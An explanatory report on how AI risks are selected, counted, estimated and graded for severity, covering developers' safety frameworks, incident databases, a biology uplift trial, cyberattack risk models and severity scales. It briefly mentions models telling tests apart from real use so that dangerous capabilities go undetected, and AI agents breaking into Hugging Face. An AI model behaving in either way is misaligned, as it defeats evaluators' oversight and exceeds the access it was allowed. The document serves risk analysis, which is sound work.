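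Raters can also overlook a harm that is grouped into a broad category. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, puts humiliating or sexual imagery under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, along with plagiarism in research and education. It puts malicious surveillance in the same subdomain as disinformation. If experts rate these subdomains, as they did in a survey by Saeri and colleagues, sexual imagery and surveillance get no separate scores. A rater who thinks mainly of plagiarism could give the whole fraud category a low severity rating.

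There is no single correct way to divide up the risks, so it is sensible to rank them at two levels of detail and be suspicious of any result that appears at only one.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

AI companies choose to cover only some of the 24 subdomains in their frontier safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses which risks to include. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. OpenAI then measures the capability for each major release and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a set threshold.

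The risk must first be *plausible*, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. The pandemic qualifies because a model might guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The criterion sets no minimum probability, so a pathway with a one-in-a-million chance could also qualify.

A risk must also be *measurable*, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for harm. Inequality probably does not meet this criterion, since no test of a model can show how thousands of employers will use it.

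OpenAI defines a *severe* harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It does not specify a period over which to count the damage. Fraud that costs $20 billion a year falls short if counted over one year, but might qualify over ten, when the total would be $200 billion.

The fourth criterion is that the harm be *net new*, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of 2021 at the same scale, at the same cost and with the same kind of perpetrator. Fraud is old, but scams run by someone who can hold thousands of convincing conversations at once for very little money might qualify.

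Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people either feel it immediately or have no feasible way to put it right. A slow rise in inequality seems to be neither, because people feel it gradually and governments can redistribute income, although they may choose not to.

Of the three invented risks, only the pandemic clearly meets all five criteria. A risk has to be possible, testable and very large, but OpenAI does not need to estimate how likely it is before deciding whether to track it.

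OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It also has five "Research Categories", which could lead to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. One is a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Another covers nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because studying nuclear weapons development fully requires access to classified information.

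Requiring risks to be measurable can exclude severe ones. A nuclear weapon could easily cause harm on the scale OpenAI worries about, yet the nuclear category is off the main list partly because it is hard to test. Barrett and colleagues advised organisations to keep such risks in the register and leave the score blank. OpenAI partly does this with its Research Categories, which it continues to study but has not set capability thresholds for.

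### What other developers track

OpenAI says it drew partly on Meta's framework for its criteria. The first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It did not separately require the risk to be measurable. The table compares the lists of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses.

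| Developer | Version | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Version 3, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned models |
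| Meta | February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| Cohere | February 2025 | Malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination, insecure code |

Four of the lists are mainly about catastrophes. Cohere instead bases its list on how its business customers use its models. A bank that buys a model to screen loan applications has more reason to worry about unlawful discrimination than about nerve agents. This approach follows NIST's advice to rank risks in context, but it gives less weight to rare disasters that would hurt people outside the bank.

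These lists change often, so any comparison of them may soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to better reflect the capabilities of future models.

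OpenAI has a second list in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. This list includes the four risks that are compulsory under the EU's Code of Practice, among them harmful manipulation and loss of control. The threshold for severity is much lower than for the first list. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident.

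The hypothetical fraud costs $20 billion a year, twenty times this threshold. It may still fall below the threshold, because the total consists of a very large number of small thefts and no single incident comes close to $1 billion. A rule that counts damage per incident is systematically more likely to include sudden disasters than common crimes.

Manipulation shows how much a list's purpose affects which risks are on it. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked "persuasion", but the company removed the category in April 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria. Manipulation returned in the second framework because of the law, apparently not because OpenAI had found new evidence of danger. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and has not yet set capability tiers for it.

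### What the lists leave out

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a category for unlawful surveillance or for sexual images made of someone without their consent. These aren't among the main risks on the other lists in the table either, although Cohere's includes the sexual exploitation of children. Bengio and colleagues group such images with scams and fraud as harms that are well documented but poorly measured.

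How companies define severity helps explain the gap. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A faked sexual image may drive its victim out of a school or a job, and surveillance may make a population afraid to protest, but neither harm consists mainly of death, injury or economic loss. Either could affect millions of people without crossing a threshold that OpenAI defines in those terms.

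Developers have reasonable arguments for a short list. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. A company that divided its attention equally among 24 categories might well track the worst ones less carefully. OpenAI handles many lesser harms through other policies, such as its ban on using its products to manipulate political views. It also argues that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as common standards for labelling AI content.

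Specialists disagreed about OpenAI's 2025 revision. Fortune (2025) reported that some welcomed its clearer categories and its attention to emerging threats, while others, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were concerned. Slattery and colleagues cite the plans of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of plans that may cover relatively few risks. Ziosi and colleagues object more to the companies' focus on what a model can do. They argue that this focus obscures how access and product design affect the danger, and that capability thresholds are poorly suited to violations of fundamental rights.

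This criticism seems right about surveillance. A police force does not need the most advanced model to search millions of private messages, so a test of frontier capabilities would miss most of the problem. But surveillance doesn't necessarily belong in the same framework as biological weapons. The case for a short list depends on whether the company, or someone else, manages the omitted harms about as seriously as the listed ones. A company could make this easy to check by publishing the risks it considered and left out, and naming the policy that covers each one.

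Bengio and colleagues do something like this for their own review. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and the 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They state this in the review and point readers to a UN scientific panel for the broader concerns. Without that note, a reader comparing the two editions might think the omitted problems had become less serious.

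### Why a clean test is weak evidence

Once a risk is on the list, a company tests its models for it. A model may pass because it lacks the dangerous capability, or because the test failed to bring the capability out. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a test can miss a capability because testers give the model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its eventual users will have, or because small changes in the wording of a prompt alter the result. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

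A model that passes a test for a dangerous skill may still have that skill. Suppose 20 out of every 100 new models have it, and the test detects it in 60% of those models, with no false alarms. The test catches 12 of the 20 and misses 8, so 8 of the 88 models that pass, or about 9%, are dangerous. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a model has the skill from 20% to about 9%, but few people would call 9% low if the skill could help someone start a pandemic.

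A pass also gives no information about harms that the company did not test for or that require no special capability. A model that knows little biology could still write excellent scam messages.

OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It treats the result of any one-off test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to use its abilities. It has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This policy can delay a harmless model or add unnecessary safeguards to it. In Astra's case, further tests confirmed within a month that the model had crossed the threshold.

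## Estimating how likely a harm is

Analysts can estimate a harm's likelihood by counting past cases, testing what a model can do, or breaking the path to the harm into steps and estimating each one. They can also ask experts and forecasters for a direct judgement. Counting works best for a common harm, such as the fraud in the invented case. An AI-assisted pandemic has never happened, so the 1% a year in that example could only come from the other methods. None of these methods works well for the slow rise in inequality.

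### Counting past incidents

The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection of AI harms, drawn mainly from press reports. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 148 new entries between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger automated list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It grew by 15% in eleven weeks, from about 17,048 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 in early December.

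The OECD figure measures news coverage rather than the number of harms. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the data come from a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. The list also includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. Recent entries include a breach of Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations, a faked photo of two South Korean actors in a romantic encounter, and a warning from Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction. Each counts as one entry. The OECD fairly describes the tool as a monitor of "media discourse".

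Many harms never reach either list. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition.

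The chances of passing each filter multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fatal robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each of six filters, while an unfair rejection by a hiring program has a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would reach the database, but fewer than 2% of the rejections. If the database contained equal numbers of both, the rejections would actually be about 34 times as common.

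Slow harms are especially likely to go unreported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that a growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. The same is true of inequality. Only 5 of the 148 new entries in Atherton's roundup concern jobs, prices or the profiling of people, but this is poor evidence that AI rarely harms workers.

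Location and language also affect the counts. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies told investors, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Editors' efforts to correct for this also change the counts. After reading about faked election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press for earlier cases. As a result, about 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

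Trends are no easier to interpret than totals. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that AI-related incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. This could reflect more harm per user, more users or more interest from journalists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention increases the number of reports, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is probably by far the larger problem. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that a report can also take months to enter a database.

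To turn a count into a likelihood, an analyst must divide it by a measure of exposure, such as the number of users or conversations. If reports double while use triples, reports per user fall by a third. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes such a calculation, corrected for late reports and for public attention, which it measures through Google searches. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this tells us little about safety because the denominator is the amount of AI news, not AI use.

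Even a perfect count of scams would not give the $20 billion in the invented case. Atherton's roundup lists 27 new entries on scams and impersonation, which range from a fake vet bill for a missing puppy to a platform reportedly used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. To learn how common AI fraud is, a government would do better to survey a random sample of households, which would also reach victims who never told a journalist.

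### What a model can do and what people do with it

Developers often rely on capability tests when there are no records of a harm. A test can show that a model answers virology questions better than most experts, but not how many people want to start a pandemic or whether they would succeed with the model's help.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a formula that keeps these questions apart. It comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*:

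P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model has a dangerous skill, thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will misuse it this year, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the misuse would cause the harm. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.45% chance of the harm. A better test could raise the first figure to 100%, but the result would still be 0.5%. Most of the uncertainty is in the other two figures, which capability tests don't measure.

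Trials with human participants can partly close this gap. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main test was whether they could complete three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

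The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The chatbots ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The participants received no protocol and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

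| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Core tasks: success rate the researchers had planned for | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: success rate that experts and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result, and the forecasts were far too high for both groups. However, participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues later pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35. AI might therefore have more than doubled the chance of success or reduced it by about 30%.

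The chatbots were weakest on DNA assembly, where they often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. This is plausible, since it's easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it than by reading instructions.

The trial is good evidence that an AI with high scores on biology tests does not necessarily enable beginners to do virologists' work. It is weaker evidence that AI doesn't help, because so few people finished. With success rates this low, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

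The trial also tested models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now well behind the best ones. Participants had only four hours of training in using them. A trained biologist might also benefit more than a novice, because an expert can spot a wrong answer. But the researchers made success easier than it would be in real life by providing the laboratory and simplifying some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

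Suppose the invented pandemic would have a 1% chance of happening each year without AI, and that AI changes only the chance of success in the laboratory. Based on the trial's estimates, the probability with AI would be anywhere from 0.69% to 2.35% a year. The expected harm would then be between about $14 billion and $47 billion a year, so we could not tell from the trial whether the pandemic ranks above or below the $20 billion of fraud.

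### Estimating a harm step by step

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists only a few published methods for modelling the path from an AI capability to a harm. One of the most detailed is a six-step method that Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, developed on cyberattacks.

The researchers choose scenarios that each combine an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity there are 560 combinations, so they keep those that are realistic and where AI is likely to help, and favour those that have been common in the past. One scenario they kept is a criminal group that locks a small company's files and demands a ransom.

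**Break each scenario into parts.** The yearly damage is the product of four quantities:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attacker has to complete several steps, such as getting into the network and then spreading through it, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. The researchers take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, and estimate the chance of each one assuming the attacker completed the one before.

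The figures for the baseline without AI come from police, government and industry data, mostly from before criminals used AI widely, and a specialist checks them. To test such checks, the researchers gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The specialist objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test involved only one person.

One step in the estimate is to choose an indicator of what AI can do. For cyberattacks, the researchers use Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. They rank the tasks in each from easiest to hardest.

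Experts link benchmark scores to the parts of the scenario by answering questions of the form "If this were the hardest task an AI could solve, how likely would an attacker with that AI be to complete this step?" They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their answers and revise them.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' estimates. A computer draws a value for every quantity from the range that one expert gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The results give a range of possible yearly damage, which allows statements such as "there is a 10% chance that the damage exceeds $1 billion".

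An example with invented figures shows how the parts interact. If 200 groups each attack 50 companies a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI lets them make 50% more attempts and raises their success rate from 2% to 3%, the expected damage more than doubles, to $225 million, because the two increases multiply.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

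*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models with this method. It grades attackers from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states). The table shows how the best AI of October 2025 changed the estimated risk in each model.

| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher (largest increase) |
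| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Theft of login details for resale | Higher |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small companies | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large companies | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage by a state | Lower |

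The large increase for phishing makes sense because AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalised emails. The two decreases are more surprising and show a weakness in how the researchers obtained the estimates.

Human experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which can take weeks. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary cybersecurity experts.

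These simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes hinder very skilled hackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower an average. Suppose the baseline allows a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $100 million, for an average of $10.9 million. An estimator who thinks only of typical cases and answers "$1 million to $3 million" lowers the average to about $2 million, even if AI has changed nothing. Part of the apparent fall in risk may be an error in how the simulated experts handled rare, very costly attacks.

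The ransomware model for small companies has estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, because there is no record of real attacks to check the estimates against. If the humans are right, the risk estimates from the other eight models are probably too low.

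Some of the method's other simplifications raise the estimates. It assumes that criminals can get around a model's safeguards, and it leaves out improvements in defence. But it also relies on experts' estimates of average damage, which tend to miss the rare attacks that do most of the harm. It is therefore unclear whether the method's estimates are too high or too low overall.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but consider the results useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. This view of the comparisons seems too generous for the eight simulated models, because comparisons are reliable only if the errors are similar in each scenario, and the results for espionage and large-company ransomware suggest that they are not. For now, the method is mainly useful for helping two people who disagree about a risk find the step where they disagree.

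### What nuclear engineering can and can't offer

The idea of building up a probability from steps is much older than AI. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for complex systems such as spacecraft and nuclear power stations, which have too few serious accidents to estimate a probability by counting them. Suppose a reactor overheats only if two pumps fail on the same day, and each fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both will fail on one day in a million. Engineers can calculate this without having seen the accident because they have good records of pump failures.

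Wisakanto and colleagues want to adapt this approach to general-purpose AI, but find that its central calculation does not work there. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. Unlike a pump, an AI system may also fail in a new way, by meeting its goal through a method its designers never considered. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

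One method for assessing AI risk starts from features of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. Assessors trace how each feature could lead to harm in society, then estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide. They write down their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

Broad bands reflect the lack of data better than a precise figure does, but they may be too broad to rank risks. If the band for the invented pandemic ran from 0.1% to 1% a year, its expected harm would be between $2 billion and $20 billion. In the next band up, it would be between $20 billion and $200 billion. The estimate of 1% is on the boundary between the two bands, so a slight change of opinion could move the pandemic from below the fraud to far above it.

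### Multiplying four guesses

The same problem arises when analysts estimate each step separately. Suppose the 1% chance of a pandemic is the product of four probabilities. The figures are invented. The last column shows the yearly chance of a pandemic if one step's probability varies across its range while the others stay at their best guesses.

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Chance of a pandemic |
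|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt this year | 50% | 30–70% | 0.6–1.4% |
| They obtain the guidance and materials | 40% | 20–60% | 0.5–1.5% |
| They produce a working pathogen | 20% | 10–40% | 0.5–2% |
| It escapes control and spreads widely | 25% | 10–50% | 0.4–2% |

Multiplying the best guesses gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1%. The widest range for any single step covers only a factor of five, but the combined chance runs from 0.06% if every step is at the bottom of its range to 8.4% if every step is at the top, a 140-fold difference. The expected harm runs from $1.2 billion to $168 billion a year.

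If the errors are unrelated, all four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If every value within a range is equally likely and the computer draws from each range separately, about 90% of the results fall between 0.4% and 3.6%. The average is 1.5%, which is higher than the best guess because two of the ranges extend further above their best guesses than below them. Using this average instead of the best guess raises the expected harm from $20 billion to $30 billion, which ranks it above the fraud instead of level with it.

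The errors may well be related, however. A more capable model could encourage more people to attempt an attack and help more of them succeed. If a developer's tests missed some of what the model can do, the estimates for several steps would be too low at once. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. If the errors are related, very low and very high results are more likely than they are in the simulation.

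Analysts can also underestimate a risk by describing only one route to the harm. If there are three independent routes, each with a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is almost 3%. Adding steps to a route makes the estimate look more rigorous but also lowers it, because each step multiplies the total by a number below one. If an attacker could skip or work around a step, the estimate will be too low.

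### Harms with no base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened under similar conditions. Insurers use base rates for house fires, and Murray and colleagues use them for ransomware. Some of the worst AI risks have no base rate because the event has never occurred.

Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is not very strict. If the yearly chance of an attack were 1%, there would be an 82% chance of seeing none in 20 years. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 98%. Twenty years without an attack therefore do little to distinguish the two, although the difference in the invented case is $18 billion of expected harm a year. Most of those years also came before AI could help anyone with biology, so they may not be a good guide to the next 20.

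A missing base rate is a particular problem for methods that estimate how much AI *multiplies* a risk. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium-processing plant. If no amateur has ever tried, the baseline is zero and any multiple of it is also zero, so an analyst has to estimate the number of future attacks directly, without past cases to work from. Loss of control has a similar problem, because an AI system can't escape human control in a world without AI, so there can be no baseline.

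Inequality is difficult for a different reason. Income data are plentiful, but researchers have no agreed way to separate the effect of AI from the effects of taxes, trade and interest rates. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for such diffuse harms. A partial solution is to define an event, such as "the poorest half of households receive a smaller share of national income in 2036 than in 2026, and AI is the main cause". Experts could estimate the probability of that event, but they would still have to agree on how to judge the cause, and the choice of threshold would affect their estimate.

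### How quickly estimates age

Estimates of how likely an older technology is to cause harm can stay accurate for years. A kettle sold today, for example, is much like one sold in 2016. Estimates for AI become outdated much faster because its capabilities change quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. By September 2026, Astra had reached the level of cyber capability that OpenAI calls critical.

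Murray and colleagues estimated the risk from the AI of October 2025 and from a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in their two benchmarks. The estimate for the hypothetical AI was significantly higher, and it is probably now the better guide. An estimate linked to benchmark scores is also easy to update, since an analyst can look up the new score instead of running another eight-week trial. But this works only until models solve all the tasks, because the benchmark can't measure any progress after that.

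Forecast risks can become actual incidents, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Analysts should therefore publish each probability with a date, the models they assumed, and the test result or incident that would make them revise it.

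## Measuring how severe a harm would be

Severity has no natural unit. Fraud takes people's money, a pandemic kills people, and a rigged election denies people a say in how they are governed. To rank these harms, somebody has to put them all on one scale. Saeri and colleagues, who built such a scale for their survey of experts, illustrate the judgement involved by asking how many deaths are equivalent to systematic voter suppression.

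### Levels described in words

Many organisations describe severity levels in words. For AI, Barrett and colleagues recommend a scale that closely follows SP 800-30, NIST's guide to assessing the risks of information systems.

| Level | Effect | Harm to individuals | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Negligible | – | – |
| Low | Limited | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries | Significant |
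| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries | Major |
| Very high | Several severe or catastrophic effects | – | – |

A severity scale with labels such as "major" and "very high" works reasonably well within one organisation. Between organisations, "major" is ambiguous, because a $5 million loss could close a start-up and barely matter to a bank. The scale also doesn't go high enough to separate the worst harms. "Very high" could describe both a factory explosion that killed two workers and bankrupted the owner and a pandemic that killed two million people.

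Barrett and colleagues extended the scale to society as a whole and listed factors that could make a harm catastrophic at that level. One is correlated failure. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same model, a single fault could hit them all at once. Other factors include bias that affects a large share of the population and goals that developers specify badly. These factors help an assessor notice that a harm could be very large, but not estimate how large. Barrett and colleagues also allow numerical estimates with set thresholds, which an assessor would need to distinguish the severity of the explosion from that of the pandemic.

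### Harms that are hard to observe

Some harms are difficult even to detect. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out the framework CSET uses to classify AI incidents. It separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as a loss of trust, which usually can't be observed directly.

One incident can cause both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk-prediction system, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. Many fell into debt, which is a tangible harm. The system also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so immigrant families suffered discrimination, which CSET classes as intangible.

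The framework grew out of a year in which CSET's annotators classified about 100 incidents. They agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In one case, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others would say the referee suffered emotional distress.

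Hoffmann and Frase left both severity and spread (how many people a harm reaches) to later work. This was sensible, since people who disagree about whether a harm happened are unlikely to agree on how bad it was. But anyone who wants to rank risks has to add levels of severity.

### A five-level scale for 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues adapted their scale from CSET's categories and the researcher Simon Mylius's severity levels. It has five levels and ten types of harm, four of which appear below. The other six are infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, human rights violations and privacy violations.

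| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
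| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years. Someone who expected moderate damage but feared a disaster might give 60 points to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic". MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several types of harm.

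Comparing harms across the columns reveals some strange rankings. Election interference is on the same level as a $10,000 loss, and an authoritarian takeover is one level below a $100 billion loss. The "minor" level also sets no limit on the number of injuries, so an accident that blinded 50,000 people and killed nobody would be "minor" if judged by the physical column alone.

The financial column also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so the $20 billion of yearly fraud in the invented case does not fall on any level. Over the survey's five years, the fraud would add up to $100 billion, which is where "catastrophic" begins. Two experts who agree on the facts could therefore rate the fraud differently, one calling it severe by rounding down the yearly figure and the other calling it catastrophic by using the five-year total.

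The gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" appeared during a pilot in which six experts thought aloud as they used the scale. "Catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion in damage, but some risks already cause more than that every year, so Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the task harder without adding much precision. They could have closed the gap without a new level by extending "severe" up to $100 billion.

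### One million deaths and $100 billion

To compare the death and money thresholds, we need to put a dollar value on a life. Governments already do this when they decide, for example, whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) sets the value of a statistical life at $9.6 million for 2015. This is a value for small reductions in risk, not a price for a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $96 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9.6 million to prevent one expected death.

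The table rounds this to $10 million, which is if anything too low after a decade of inflation. It compares the thresholds for the top three levels and treats "casualties" as deaths.

| Level | Deaths | Value of those deaths | Financial loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $10 million | $1 million | 10 |
| Severe | 100 | $1 billion | $100 million | 10 |
| Catastrophic | 1 million | $10 trillion | $100 billion | 100 |

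At the top level, the threshold of a million deaths is worth a hundred times as much as the threshold of $100 billion. The financial threshold was originally $10 billion, which made the gap a thousandfold, so raising it after the pilot made the scale more consistent. The two thresholds would be equal if the financial one were raised to $10 trillion or the other lowered to 10,000 deaths.

Suppose one AI risk would kill 100,000 people and another would cost investors $150 billion. At $10 million a life, the deaths are nearly seven times as bad. Yet an expert who judged the first risk only by deaths would call it severe, and would call the second catastrophic. If experts gave a 10% chance of catastrophe to each of two risks, one judged by deaths and the other by money, the two harms could differ a hundredfold in size.

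The rule about using the highest level reduces this problem, because a disaster that killed 100,000 people would probably also cost more than $100 billion. But it also means that the death threshold would seldom determine the severity level. The hypothetical pandemic does $2 trillion of damage, which is catastrophic in the money column. If that damage consisted entirely of deaths valued at $10 million each, it would represent 200,000 deaths, which is only "severe" in the physical column.

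Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms described at the same severity level may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts may also have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, or imagined different routes to the same level. Sudden security disasters may have been easier to picture than gradual social changes. Small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the researchers use 10% only as a reference point.

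The researchers defend their scale by saying they needed a common one and used the best they could find. They propose a separate study in which experts would first agree on the scale. That seems the right remedy, and the death and money columns are the obvious place to start because anyone can check them with a calculator.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Other definitions of "catastrophic" differ even more. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, imposes duties on developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An earlier version set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people,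 according to a California Assembly analysis.

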